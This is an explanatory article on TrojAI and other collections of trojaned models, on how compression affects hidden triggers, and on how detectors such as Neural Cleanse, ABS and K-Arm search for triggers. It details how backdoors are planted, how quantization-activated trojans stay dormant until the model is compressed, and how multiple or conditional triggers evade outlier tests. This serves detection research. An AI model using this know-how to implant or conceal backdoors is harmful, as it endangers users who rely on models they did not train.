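# Datasets for detecting trojans in neural networks, and how they test whether a compressed model still hides a trigger

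## What is a trojan in a neural network, and how can compression affect it?

A trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behaviour implanted in a neural network that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the network works normally. The first examples, in 2017, were image classifiers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research program TrojAI, also describes trojans in language models, malware detectors and game-playing agents. To test whether trojans can be detected in a trained network, researchers train large collections of networks, implant trojans in some of them, and run detection programs to identify which ones have trojans.

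Many owners compress a trained network before using it, to save memory and computing time. Compression either alters the weights that hold a trojan or replaces them with new ones. This may or may not remove the trojan, and a detector that worked on the original network may not work on the compressed one.

### The trigger, and two ways to measure a network

A classifier that sorts photographs of traffic signs into 43 classes could be trained to label any sign with a small white square on it as a speed limit. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, built a network of this kind. They shrank the photographs in a German traffic-sign benchmark to 32 by 32 pixels, put a white square of 3 by 3 pixels in the bottom right corner of a tenth of the training images, and relabelled those images as one fixed class. They otherwise trained the network normally. From the relabelled images, it learned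 to give the square, which fills 9 of the 1,024 pixels, more weight than the rest of the picture.

Write x for an image, y for its true class, f for the network and t for the class the attacker wants. Adding the trigger is then a function T:

T(x) = (1 − m) · x + m · p

Here m is a mask that equals 1 at the nine pixels and 0 everywhere else, p is the pattern (white), and the multiplication runs pixel by pixel. The target behaviour is whatever the network does when the trigger is present, in this case the output t. In a language model it might be a refusal to answer. Two numbers describe the network:

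clean accuracy = share of ordinary test images for which f(x) = y

attack success rate (ASR) = share of triggered test images for which f(T(x)) = t

Pandey and Ye measured a clean accuracy of 96.0 percent and an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.4 percent. Their network classifies about 960 of 1,000 ordinary signs correctly, but when the square is pasted onto those signs, it classifies about 994 of them as the target class.

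An attack success rate (ASR) needs a baseline, because a sticker can cause errors in a clean network too. In *BadNets*, the paper that introduced the attack, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) put a yellow square on US traffic signs. The square lowered a clean network's accuracy from 90.0 to 82.0 percent, and that of a network trained to misread marked signs from 86.4 to 1.3 percent. Only the drop beyond the clean network's own is due to the trojan.

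The usual accuracy test misses all this because nobody puts the square on the test images. Clean accuracy depends only on what f does with ordinary photographs, so the attacker can choose what it does with marked ones. In another experiment by Gu and colleagues, a trojaned network scored 89.3 percent on clean signs, against 90.0 percent for the untrojaned network, and classified 90.3 percent of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. With a flower sticker as the trigger, the trojaned network scored 90.2 percent on clean signs, slightly higher than the untrojaned one. A larger test set would measure clean accuracy more precisely but would not reveal the trojan. Trying random stickers does not help much either. Nine pixels with three colour values each, on a scale of 256, allow about 10^65 patterns at a single position, and the tester does not know the trigger's size or position.

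Two other kinds of failure can make a network behave as if it had a trojan. A badly trained network may consistently misread one class of sign. Any network, even one nobody has tampered with, is also vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone optimises after training to fool it. Reese and colleagues report that both caused false alarms throughout their program. A patch that makes a network read a stop sign as a speed limit could be an adversarial patch or a trigger. It is a trigger only if someone trained the network to respond to it that way.

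### The buyer's position

The person deciding about the traffic-sign classifier usually did not train it. Gu and colleagues describe a user who either pays an outside party to train the network or downloads a finished one from a public repository. The outside party can do anything during training, including setting weights by hand, as long as the network has the agreed architecture and reaches the agreed accuracy on images the user has held back.

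The buyer receives a file of weights, which they can inspect, and can run the network on any input. They normally also have a small set of clean images, but the seller keeps the training data. The buyer doesn't know the trigger, the target class, or whether there is a trojan, and must judge the network as a whole before using it.

This differs from looking for poisoned training data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists training-data cleaning, trigger reconstruction and the inspection of finished models as separate classes of defence. Activation Clustering, a data-cleaning method, groups the training images by the network's internal responses to them, in the hope that the relabelled ones form a cluster. It was designed for someone who has those images, but the buyer doesn't have them. TrojAI largely excluded poisoned-data detection for that reason.

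The buyer's task also differs from filtering inputs at run time. A filter called STRIP blends each incoming photograph with several clean ones and checks whether the prediction still varies. If the network predicts "speed limit" for every blend, the photograph probably carries a trigger. Such a filter can be useful once the classifier is in use, but it can't detect anything until the network is shown a sign with the trigger on it.

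### Three ways to compress a network

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Training normally produces 32-bit numbers, and quantization rounds them to a coarse grid. In the symmetric form that Pandey and Ye use, a weight w becomes

Q(w) = s · clamp(round(w / s), −2^(b−1), 2^(b−1) − 1), with s = max|w| / (2^(b−1) − 1)

where b is the number of bits, s is the distance between neighbouring grid points, and "clamp" cuts off anything beyond the ends of the grid. Suppose the largest weight in a layer is 0.889. With 8 bits the step is 0.889 / 127 = 0.007, so a weight of 0.300 lies 42.86 steps from zero, rounds to 43 steps and becomes 0.301. With 4 bits the step is 0.889 / 7 = 0.127. The same weight lies 2.36 steps from zero, rounds to 2 and becomes 0.254.

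The rounding error can reach half a step, which is 0.0035 with 8 bits and 0.0635 with 4. Every weight smaller than 0.0635 in magnitude therefore becomes zero in the 4-bit version. A single very large weight increases the step, and so the possible error, for all the others. *Low-bit Model Quantization for Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) surveys the remedies, which include cutting off extreme values and giving each channel of a layer its own step. Some methods round a finished network, while others retrain it with the rounding in place. The same network can therefore have several 4-bit versions with different weights.

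Pruning removes weights, or whole channels, that contribute little to the output. One simple rule sets the smallest half of the weights to zero. Another removes neurons that hardly respond to clean images.

In distillation, a smaller "student" network learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". For traffic signs, the student would see a photograph with the teacher's 43 class probabilities and train until its own probabilities matched. The student need not inherit any of the teacher's weights, in which case a trojan can reach it only through the teacher's outputs. A student language model commonly either learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every next word or trains only on text the teacher has written, which carries much less information. As *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) points out, engineers can also combine compression methods, for instance by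 distilling and then quantizing, and the order matters.

### What can happen to the trojan

Determining how compression changed the network's response to the white square trigger requires measuring attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy on both the original and the compressed network, using the same images.

The trigger may still work after rounding. Rounding applies to all weights alike, so a network that still classifies ordinary signs correctly may well still respond to the square.

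Compression may also make the trojan work less often. Even if the attack success rate (ASR) falls from 99 to 40 percent, an attacker who can mark several signs, or the same sign on several days, does not need a much higher rate.

A third possibility is that the trigger stops working, so that marked signs produce the target class no more often than they do in a clean network. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in their traffic-sign network that fired only when the sticker was present, and pruning that removes those neurons should disable the trojan. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) includes pruning and 4-bit quantization among the defences it tests on language models. But a low ASR proves little if the network has broken down along with the trojan. A high ASR can also mislead, because a broken classifier that labels every sign "speed limit" has an ASR of 100 percent, and only its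 clean accuracy shows that it is broken.

Finally, the trigger may begin to work only after compression. Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, define this case by four conditions. The original network classifies both clean and marked inputs correctly, while the quantized one classifies clean inputs correctly but assigns marked ones to the attacker's class. Such a trojan is dormant until the buyer compresses the network. On the 4-bit grid above, a weight of 0.190 rounds down to 0.127, and a weight of 0.191 rounds up to 0.254. Changing the weight by 0.001 therefore has almost no effect on the original network but changes the rounded weight by 0.127. By making such changes to very many weights, an attacker can train a network that misbehaves only after rounding.

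The attacker does not control how the buyer will quantize the model, but can target widely used formats. In language models, quantization itself may act as the trigger. *ReQOR* (2026) considers models that, once quantized, insert the attacker's content into their answers, refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones, with no special phrase in the prompt. Pruning can also activate a dormant trojan.

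How compression affects a trojan depends on the details of the method. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) distilled student models from teacher models that refused nearly every triggered prompt. The students' refusal rates ranged from 0 to 85.5 percent.

Detection may also become harder in any of these cases. ASR depends on what the network does with marked signs, whereas a detector has to work from the weights or from the network's responses to inputs the detector constructs, and compression changes both. Pandey and Ye found that after 8-bit rounding the trigger worked as well as before, but the one detector that had found it no longer did. A dormant trojan is hard to detect in the original network because the behaviour a scan looks for is not there yet.

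### How to score a detector

A detector takes in a whole network and returns a score, higher for networks that look more suspicious. The usual summary of its performance is the AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve plots the share of trojaned networks that the detector flags against the share of clean ones that it flags by mistake, as the cut-off moves from strict to lenient. The area beneath it equals the probability that a random trojaned network scores higher than a random clean one:

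AUROC = (pairs in which the trojaned network scores higher + half of the ties) / all pairs of one trojaned and one clean network

Suppose a detector scores five traffic-sign classifiers. The three trojaned ones receive 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the two clean ones receive 0.5 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a trojaned classifier with a clean one, and the detector scores the trojaned one higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.5. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering would give 1.

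The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would stay the same if the detector divided them all by ten. TrojAI eventually adopted it as the main measure partly because an earlier one had penalised detectors whose probabilities were badly calibrated. But ignoring the size of the scores is a weakness for a buyer with a single network, who has nothing to rank it against and needs a cut-off. In the example, a cut-off of 0.6 flags neither clean network but misses one of the three trojaned ones, while a cut-off of 0.3 catches all three but also flags one clean network. The AUROC is 0.83 either way. Five networks are also far too few to judge a detector by. If the third trojaned network had scored 0.6 instead of 0.4, the AUROC would have been a perfect 1.

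## How are collections of models with known triggers built?

Researchers train their own test models because downloaded models don't come with a record of which have trojans. The largest such effort is TrojAI, a program of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. According to the program's web page, *TrojAI*, IARPA met prospective contractors on 26 February 2019 and published its call for proposals on 2 May. Work began in 2020.

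IARPA hired four groups to build detectors, led by ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International. Other institutions, chiefly NIST, built the models and ran the tests, so the people writing detectors did not choose the trojans they had to find. Reese and colleagues recount in their final report of January 2026 that IARPA extended the program in 2022 to more kinds of model, and to removing trojans as well as finding them.

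The program ran in rounds, each with its own collection of models. NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models for these rounds, about half of them trojaned, with 3,258.6 GB of weights in all. Grouped by kind, the final report's counts are:

| Kind of model | Collections | Models | Weights (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification and similar language tasks | 6 | 6,882 | 1,087.5 |
| Image classification | 6 | 6,790 | 1,042.3 |
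| Cyber security, such as malware detection | 6 | 2,568 | 44.5 |
| Reinforcement learning (game-playing agents) | 4 | 1,912 | 61.2 |
| Object detection | 2 | 918 | 207.6 |
| Large language models | 3 | 194 | 815.4 |

The large language models, with up to 9 billion parameters, make up 1 percent of the models but a quarter of the weights. The 360 detectors of malicious PDF files take up only about 61 megabytes in total. Evaluators could therefore include thousands of small networks but only a few dozen to a hundred or so large ones per round, so there is less evidence about large models.

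### Each round as an experiment

NIST planned the rounds as designed experiments so that they would also show what makes a trojan hard to detect. In a designed experiment, the experimenter varies a few properties on purpose, records others, and checks whether the outcome changes with them. NIST's *image-classification-jun2020* documents the first round, for which the evaluators trained 1,000 public models and 200 more for testing. The models sorted invented traffic signs, pasted onto photographs of roads, into five classes.

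The evaluators varied three properties: the network architecture (one of three), the share of the sign that the trigger covered (about 6 or about 20 percent), and the share of relevant training images that carried the trigger (about 10 or about 50 percent). The trigger was a polygon of one colour. They chose its colour and number of sides (3 to 12) at random and recorded both for each model. They also varied the weather, viewing angle, zoom and position of the sign, because any competent classifier has to cope with those.

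In that round, NIST plotted detection error against the trigger's size, its frequency in training, and the model's architecture, and found no clear pattern for any of them, even though one would expect a large trigger that appears in half of the images to be easier to find than a small, rare one. The result covers only plain polygons on synthetic signs, but it was a reason to look for other factors that make detection difficult.

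The second round, NIST's *image-classification-aug2020*, therefore changed the kind of trigger. Some models respond to a polygon and others to an Instagram-style filter that changes the colours of the entire picture. The trojan affects one class, two classes or all of them. The models have between 5 and 25 classes and come from more than twenty architectures. Filters are a problem for many detectors because, as Reese and colleagues explain, they look for a compact patch that flips the prediction, and a filter has no single location in the picture.

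NIST moved on from the second round early, citing "concerns over false positives in the Round 2 data" (Kulp-McDowall, 2020, *Round 3 is Now Live!*). The third round kept the same design but added adversarial training, in which the network also learns from inputs altered to fool it. NIST's *image-classification-dec2020* lists two such methods at several strengths. This training makes a network harder to fool with an arbitrary patch, so if a patch does flip its predictions, the cause is more likely to be an implanted trigger.

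Text triggers need their own precautions, because a phrase added to a film review could change the predicted sentiment simply by being positive. For the text round described in NIST's *nlp-sentiment-classification-mar2021*, the evaluators ran each candidate trigger through 100 clean models to check that it was neutral. The triggers that passed included the character "^", the word "cromulent" and the sentence "I watched an 8D movie." Readers are less likely to notice a common phrase than a rare word, but ordinary users may type the phrase and set off the trojan by accident.

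In the malware rounds, an altered file still had to be one that could exist. Reese and colleagues describe PDF classifiers that receive 135 measurements of each document, such as its page count. The evaluators kept a modified set of measurements only if a valid PDF could have produced it. They put the trigger into harmless files and left the labels unchanged, so the classifier learned to associate the trigger with harmless files. Because every label was correct, inspecting the labels would not have revealed the tampering.

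To plant triggers in game-playing agents, the evaluators changed the reward. In one round, the agent had to cross a grid to reach a green square while avoiding lethal "lava" squares. When the trigger was present during training, the agent earned its reward for stepping into lava. The first triggers distorted the agent's view, which a real attacker could do only by interfering between the sensor and the network. A later version used a cross of five lava squares, which the game's random layout can produce. An attacker who can arrange objects in the agent's surroundings could create such a trigger without touching the agent.

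The evaluators also adjusted the difficulty. While preparing a round on Android malware, they tested existing detectors, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against one way of choosing the trigger. When TrojAI (2020) announced the fourth round in *Round4 Is Now Live*, it mentioned "the usual ratcheting up of the difficulty". A lower score in a later round therefore doesn't show that detectors got worse, and detectors may have improved even if scores stayed the same.

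### Triggers that work only under certain conditions

From the fourth round on, many TrojAI triggers work only if another condition is met, unlike the white square in the traffic-sign example, which worked on any sign. A model can also have several triggers, up to four in the image rounds, each with its own source and target class.

A class-conditional trigger works on only one class. A red polygon might make the model classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign but have no effect on a yield sign. A spatial condition requires the trigger to be in a certain place, such as the bottom left of the sign or the first half of a review. A spectral condition requires the trigger to be a certain colour, so a blue polygon would not work in place of a red one of the same shape.

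A network learns such conditions only if training forces it to. If the evaluators had put the red polygon only on stop signs and relabelled those as speed limits, the network could have learned the simpler rule "red polygon means speed limit" and applied it to every sign. To prevent this, they also put the polygon on yield signs and other classes and left those labels correct. The polygon alone then no longer predicts the answer, so the network has to combine it with the class of the sign. They also included triggers in the wrong place or colour, again with correct labels. The resulting network has been trained on many polygons but responds to few of them, which gives a detector more false leads.

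The condition also determines how to measure the attack success rate. Suppose a classifier has 20 equally common classes and a trigger that always works, but only on stop signs. If a tester puts the trigger on every test image, only one in twenty changes to the target class because of it, so the trojan appears to fail, even though its success rate on stop signs is 100 percent. To check whether the trigger still works after compression, a tester therefore needs to know both the trigger and its condition. Testers can do this with the collections because NIST publishes a settings file for each model and, from the third round on, a small set of example images with the trigger already in place.

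Object detectors draw a box around each object they recognise, so a trigger could delete, add or move a box, as well as change its class. In one example, a model misses the zebra with a patch on it but detects the rest of the herd. Some triggers affect only the object they are on, while others are in the background and affect every object of a class.

### Which models the evaluators accepted

Training with a trigger does not always produce a working trojan, and it can damage the network. The evaluators therefore tested each model and released only those that passed. In the early image rounds, clean accuracy had to exceed 99 percent. For sentiment classification, a harder task, NIST required clean accuracy of at least 80 percent and a trigger that worked at least 95 percent of the time.

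Both thresholds keep the labels "clean" and "trojaned" meaningful. Requiring high accuracy on clean inputs reduces the false alarms that badly trained networks cause. This protection is weaker in the text round, where a model at the 80 percent minimum misjudges one ordinary review in five. The trigger threshold ensures that a model labelled "trojaned" has a working trojan.

The evaluators trained far more models than they used. Reese and colleagues count 28,235 "leftovers", with 1,232 GB of weights, and more than half (15,464) come from the sentiment round of March 2021. NIST released them separately in May 2025. According to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025), some were extras, while others fell short on accuracy or attack success rate, and they "should not be considered high quality". Users have to check each model's metadata to see which kind it is.

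Because of this selection, the trojans in the released models work almost every time at full precision. If rounding or pruning cuts a trigger's success rate to 40 percent, the compressed network resembles a rejected model more than any trojaned model in the main collection. Anyone developing a detector on the released models therefore has few partly working trojans to work with. The rejected models may include some, but nobody selected them to represent the effects of compression.

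Some models were mislabeled despite the checks. In the first round, a software bug left six models labeled "poisoned" without a trigger, including two of the 100 test models. The sentiment round of March 2021 had a more serious fault, which affected more than 150 of the 1,656 training models and 47 of the 504 test models. NIST found that it had introduced triggers into supposedly clean models while packaging the data. It advised researchers to use the next round instead, which is similar.

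These labelling errors can lower even a perfect detector's score. Suppose half of the 504 test models were labelled "clean", so that 47 of those 252 actually had triggers. A perfect detector would give these 47 the same high score as the correctly labelled trojaned models. Comparing a model from each group would produce a tie, which counts as half, so the detector's AUROC would be (205 + 47/2) / 252, or about 0.91. Small differences between detectors in that round therefore mean little unless the researchers excluded the contaminated models.

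### Training from scratch or fine-tuning

An attacker can insert a trojan by training a network from scratch on data that contains the trigger, or by fine-tuning (briefly training further) a network that is already trained. Both methods produce working trojans, but the resulting collections pose different problems for a detector.

Networks trained from scratch start with random weights, and two that start with different weights can reach the same accuracy but end up with quite different weights. If one of them has a trojan, subtracting the other's weights doesn't help find it, because the weights differ everywhere.

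Fine-tuning changes the weights much less. If the original model has weights w₀ and the fine-tuned version has weights w, a detector with access to both can examine the difference w − w₀, which isolates the effect of the extra training, including any trojan. Models fine-tuned from one source also resemble each other closely, so an unusual one stands out. Reese and colleagues report that fine-tuning made detection significantly easier for weight-analysis methods, which use only the parameters. Methods that search for the trigger itself did better on models trained from scratch. The way evaluators make the models therefore partly determines which kind of detector performs better.

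TrojAI trained models from scratch wherever it could, to make the test harder and, in the evaluators' view, more realistic. It fine-tuned public models for object detection and for all large language models, which were too expensive to train from scratch. The scratch-trained collections may not be the more realistic ones, though, because Reese and colleagues themselves describe an attacker who downloads a model from a public repository such as Hugging Face, fine-tunes a trojan into it and uploads it again under a similar name. A buyer who recognises the source of such a model can compare it with the original, which is not possible with a model trained from scratch.

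Compression makes the comparison less reliable. In the 4-bit example above, rounding can move a weight by up to 0.0635. If fine-tuning moved most weights by much less than that, the difference between a quantized copy and the original source would be mostly rounding error, which could hide the trojan's effect.

### Keeping the test models secret

NIST divided the models in most rounds into three sets. It published the training set with labels so teams could develop their detectors. It kept the test set on its own machines and used it for the official scores. It also kept a holdout set to check whether a good score on the test set was genuine.

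To take part, a team packed its detector and all the software it needed into a single file, called a container, and sent it to NIST. NIST ran the detector once for each model, on a virtual machine without a network connection, and recorded the probability it returned. The team then received its score. Outside groups could also register and submit detectors, although Reese and colleagues write that fewer did so than hoped.

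NIST withheld the test models from the teams because the program's goal was software that a buyer could run without an expert. A team with access to the models could have studied each one and decided the answer itself, so the score would have measured the researchers' skill. The sealed test required extra engineering, since research code often depends on its author being there to restart it.

The time limit also affected the results. In the second round, a detector had 24 hours for 144 models, or 10 minutes each. For the third round, Kulp-McDowall announced a limit of 36 hours for 288 models, or 7.5 minutes each. A method that tries every possible target class in a 25-class network has to run quickly to meet these limits, and the scores do not measure how well it would do with a day per model.

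A sealed test set can still leak information through its scores. Teams could submit a detector roughly every 12 hours and use each score to adjust it, so after enough attempts it might suit only those particular test models. NIST checked for this with the holdout set, on which the teams received no running feedback. *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (TrojAI, 2020) reported the holdout results of the teams that had met the first-round target. The two best teams met it again, with AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.92, while two others missed it at just under 0.90.

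NIST concluded that the teams collectively had not overfitted the test set. That seems fair for the leading team, but the holdout set had only 100 models, and half of the teams that had passed on the test models failed on the holdout models. NIST has since published the test and holdout sets of the early rounds, so a score that a paper reports on them today doesn't come from hidden models, unless its authors submitted the detector while the round was running.

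The training sets became smaller over the years. The sentiment round of March 2021 had 1,656 training models, and its successor a month later had 48. Some later rounds offered only one clean model and one trojaned one. NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024*, which describes a language-model round, lists two training models, both trojaned, although the final report gives the number as 12. With a thousand labelled examples, a team can train a classifier to tell trojaned networks from clean ones without understanding how they differ, and the classifier may rely on patterns left by the way the makers built the collection. Training such a classifier is impossible with two examples, so the smaller sets brought the test closer to the position of a buyer, who usually has no labelled examples.

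NIST's *Results* cautions that leaderboard scores apply only to the dataset used and "do not indicate general purpose trojan detection algorithm quality". Because the holdout models come from the same process as the training and test models, they can't reveal whether a detector has adapted to the way TrojAI makes trojans, only whether it has adapted to particular networks.

### From cross-entropy to AUROC

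At first, NIST ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which measures how far the stated probabilities are from the truth. If p is the probability that a detector gives for a trojan, and y is 1 for a trojaned model and 0 for a clean one, the penalty for that model is

penalty = −[y · ln(p) + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p)]

and the score is the average over all models, with lower values being better. A detector that answers 0.5 every time scores 0.693. To pass the first round, a detector had to score below 0.3465, half of that.

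The penalty grows without limit for confident mistakes. A detector that gives a clean model a 0.9 probability of being trojaned gets a penalty of 2.3. At 0.999 the penalty is 6.9, and at 1 it is infinite, although a user with a cut-off of 0.5 would make the same mistake in each case. Teams soon learned to clip their probabilities, for instance to between 0.05 and 0.95, so that no single error could distort the average too much. They also spent a lot of time calibrating their outputs, which improved their scores without making their detectors better at finding trojans.

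Cross-entropy also penalized cautious detectors. A detector that gives every trojaned model a 0.6 probability of being trojaned, and every clean model 0.4, separates the two groups perfectly and has an AUROC of 1. But its cross-entropy is 0.51, which would have failed the first round. NIST had shown AUROC alongside cross-entropy since the early rounds and eventually made AUROC the main measure. For the rounds on removing trojans, it instead used a score called Fidelity, which combines the drop in ASR with the accuracy the model keeps.

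### Other collections and toolkits

Some groups publish software for making trojaned models instead of the models themselves, and TrojAI published both. In *The TrojAI Software Framework*, Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley (2020) presented open-source tools for generating marked datasets and training many networks on them. They trained many classifiers of handwritten digits and found that the kind of trigger, the share of marked images and the number of images per training step all affected whether a classifier learned the trojan. They then ran Neural Cleanse, an early detector that reconstructs a possible trigger for each class, on the trojaned classifiers, and it flagged about 18 percent of them. This low figure suggests that a detector can do badly on trojans its inventors did not make, even when the task is among the easiest in machine learning.

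BackdoorBench and TrojanZoo are toolkits for comparing published attacks and defences on image classifiers. The original 2022 BackdoorBench study tested eight attacks against nine defences with several architectures, datasets and shares of marked images, for a total of 8,000 combinations. The eight attacks cover more ways of implanting a trojan than TrojAI's image rounds, which all worked by marking and relabelling training images. However, many of the defences clean the training data or repair the network, so the results are less relevant to the buyer's task.

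Odyssey, from 2020, is closer to TrojAI in form because it is a fixed collection of more than 3,000 clean and trojaned image classifiers. In the same year, Kolouri and colleagues trained thousands of image classifiers to develop universal litmus patterns. These are a small set of artificial images, optimised so that a network's responses to them reveal whether it has a trojan. Neither collection includes text models, game-playing agents or malware detectors, and neither came with a sealed test of the kind NIST ran.

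In all of these collections, the people who implanted the trojans were not trying to hide them from a detector. The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2022 added a contest in which entrants tried to make their trojans hard to detect. Its organisers accepted only submissions whose trojaned networks had an average attack success rate of at least 97 percent.

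## How do detectors search for a trigger they have not been told about?

The buyer of the traffic-sign classifier can't try every possible sticker, but can calculate how the network's output would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. That rate of change is a gradient. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights, but a detector can keep the weights fixed and use gradients to adjust the image, step by step, until the network outputs a chosen class. Researchers call this trigger inversion because the search starts from a wrong answer and works back to an input that produces it.

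The search nearly always finds a pattern that changes the classifier's output, but this doesn't prove there is a trojan. Any classifier will misclassify a stop sign as a speed limit sign if enough of it is painted over. The pattern's size is better evidence. In a clean network, a pattern that makes every sign register as a speed limit sign has to cover much of the picture, whereas in a trojaned network a few pixels may be enough.

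### Neural Cleanse

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, built a detector on this difference in size. For a suspected target class t, it looks for a mask m and a pattern p that solve

minimise over m and p: ℓ(t, f((1 − m) · x + m · p)) + λ · |m|, for all clean images x

The expression inside f is the trigger function T from the traffic-sign example, except that m and p are now unknown. The loss ℓ is small when the network confidently outputs t, |m| is the sum of the mask's values, and λ sets how heavily the mask's size counts. Mask values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so a pixel can be partly covered and the search can move in small steps. The program adjusts λ as it runs so that the network still outputs t for more than 99 percent of the images when the pattern is applied. One pattern has to work on all the images, whereas an attacker can tailor an ordinary adversarial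 example to a single image.

The detector repeats the search with every class as t, so a classifier with 43 classes yields 43 candidate triggers. In one test, Wang and colleagues planted a white square of 4 by 4 pixels, which has a mask size of 16, and the search recovered a pattern of size 14.71 in the same place. The match was much worse for a face-recognition network that other researchers had trojaned by targeting particular neurons. The planted trigger had a mask size of 3,481, while the recovered one measured 311 and lay in a different part of the picture. The recovered pattern still set off the trojan, so it was good evidence that the network had one, but it did not show what the attacker's trigger looked like.

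To decide whether one of the candidates is unusually small, Neural Cleanse uses the median absolute deviation (MAD). It takes the median of all the trigger sizes, calculates how far each size lies from it, and takes the median of those distances. The anomaly index of a class is then

anomaly index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 · MAD)

and the detector flags a class if its trigger is smaller than the median and its index exceeds 2.

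Suppose a ten-class network yields triggers of size 48, 50, 52, 55, 47, 53, 51, 49, 54 and 18. The median is 50.5. The distances from it are 2.5, 0.5, 1.5, 4.5, 3.5, 2.5, 0.5, 1.5, 3.5 and 32.5, and their median is 2.5. The last class therefore scores 32.5 / (1.4826 × 2.5), or about 8.8, far above the threshold. The next most unusual size, 55, scores only 1.2. A test based on the mean and standard deviation would be less sensitive, because the 18 would pull the mean down to 47.7 and raise the standard deviation to 10.2. The suspicious class would then lie only 2.9 standard deviations from the mean.

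Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it equal to the standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. *Neural Cleanse* states that a value above 2 has a more than 95 percent probability of being an outlier. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) restates this as a 95 percent chance that the model has a backdoor, which does not follow. In a normal distribution, about 2.3 percent of values lie more than two standard deviations below the median, so a clean classifier with 43 classes would have about one such class by chance.

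Real trigger sizes are less regular than that, but the test did well in the original experiments, where all six trojaned networks had an index above 3 and their clean counterparts stayed below 2. In a trojaned face-recognition network with 1,283 classes, however, the detector also flagged 23 classes that nobody had tampered with. Having very few classes is also a problem, since the five-class networks of TrojAI's first round provide only five sizes from which to judge what is normal.

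### Where the search for a small patch fails

Neural Cleanse needs the network's gradients and a set of correctly labelled clean images. It also assumes that the trigger is small, that it works on images from every class, and that most classes are not targets.

Wang and colleagues tested some of these assumptions. In their traffic-sign network, a white square escaped detection once it was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, or 19 percent of the picture. The limit was 39 percent in the face network with 1,283 classes, where it takes a larger change to push images into an untampered class. An attacker could also defeat the outlier test by adding triggers for many classes. The test failed when more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign classes had their own triggers, because small triggers were no longer unusual, although the search still recovered each one.

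Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, found tighter limits for Neural Cleanse on a different image classifier. It detected every trigger that covered up to 4 percent of the picture and none that covered more than 6 percent. For 6 percent triggers, its detection rate fell from about 67 percent with 50,000 clean images to 20 percent with one image per class. Detection is difficult partly because real objects have features that act like triggers. With "airplane" as the target class, the search sometimes recovered the planted yellow rectangle and sometimes a shape like a wing, depending on its random starting point.

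Triggers that work on inputs from only one class make the search much longer. The detector has to test every pair of source and target classes, which for 43 classes means 1,806 searches instead of 43. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that Neural Cleanse could not finish scanning a 23-class model from TrojAI's second round in 15 hours, when the TrojAI program allowed about ten minutes.

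### ABS: stimulating one neuron at a time

ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) examines a network's neurons before it searches for a trigger. Liu and colleagues reasoned that a network trained to respond to a trigger probably has a neuron that detects it and overrides the rest of the image. ABS tries to find that neuron by setting neurons' activations directly, without needing an image that would produce them.

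ABS first runs a clean image through the network and records every neuron's activation. It then varies one neuron's activation while holding the others in its layer at their recorded values, and measures the output for each class. In an example from the paper, a neuron has an activation of 20 on an ordinary picture. When ABS raises it to about 70, the output for "car" jumps from 0.1 to 1.2 and the network's prediction changes. ABS repeats this with images of other classes, since a trigger should have the same effect on all of them.

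For each neuron and class, it records the smallest rise in output that it saw on any image. The neuron's score is the gap between its highest-scoring class and the runner-up:

score(neuron) = largest rise − second-largest rise

Using the gap between the increases in class outputs filters out neurons that represent a feature shared by two classes, because those neurons raise both outputs. In principle, ABS could calculate a neuron's whole response curve exactly, but the computation can grow exponentially with the number of layers. ABS therefore samples points along the curve and adds more wherever the curve appears to bend.

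ABS treats a neuron with a high score as a candidate and uses gradients to look for an input pattern that drives its activation into the suspicious range. It reports a trojan if that pattern changes the network's answer on the clean images. This check usually rules out an ordinary neuron because its activation is tied to those of its neighbours, so no pattern can push that neuron alone so far.

This procedure works with one clean image per class and does not require the trigger to be small. It can also search for a simple colour filter by looking for a transformation of the whole image instead of a patch. Liu and colleagues tested it on 177 trojaned and 144 clean networks, and in most settings it detected more than 90 percent of the trojans. They also scanned 30 networks downloaded from the internet and found suspicious behaviour in at least one.

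ABS did much worse on models its designers had not made. It assumes that a single neuron can set off the target behaviour and that the trigger works on every class. In one model from TrojAI's first round, the relevant neuron ranked 134th in the stimulation test, but Shen and colleagues had set ABS to examine only the top ten. On NIST's sealed test models, its AUROC fell from 0.70 in the first round to 0.48 in the fourth, no better than guessing. Careless testing by rivals probably doesn't explain these results, since several people worked on both ABS and K-Arm.

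### K-Arm: deciding which class to search next

Wang and colleagues had already tried to save time by searching briefly for a trigger for every class, then finishing only the most promising searches. In some TrojAI models, this shortcut discards the true target class because its trigger starts out large and shrinks only later in the search. K-Arm keeps every search open and repeatedly chooses which to continue. Its name comes from the "multi-armed bandit" problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts.

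For N classes there are N searches for triggers that work on every class and N(N − 1) for triggers that work on one, or N² in total. K-Arm runs each for two short rounds. After that it usually continues the search with the highest value of

A = (first trigger size − current size) / time spent + β / current size

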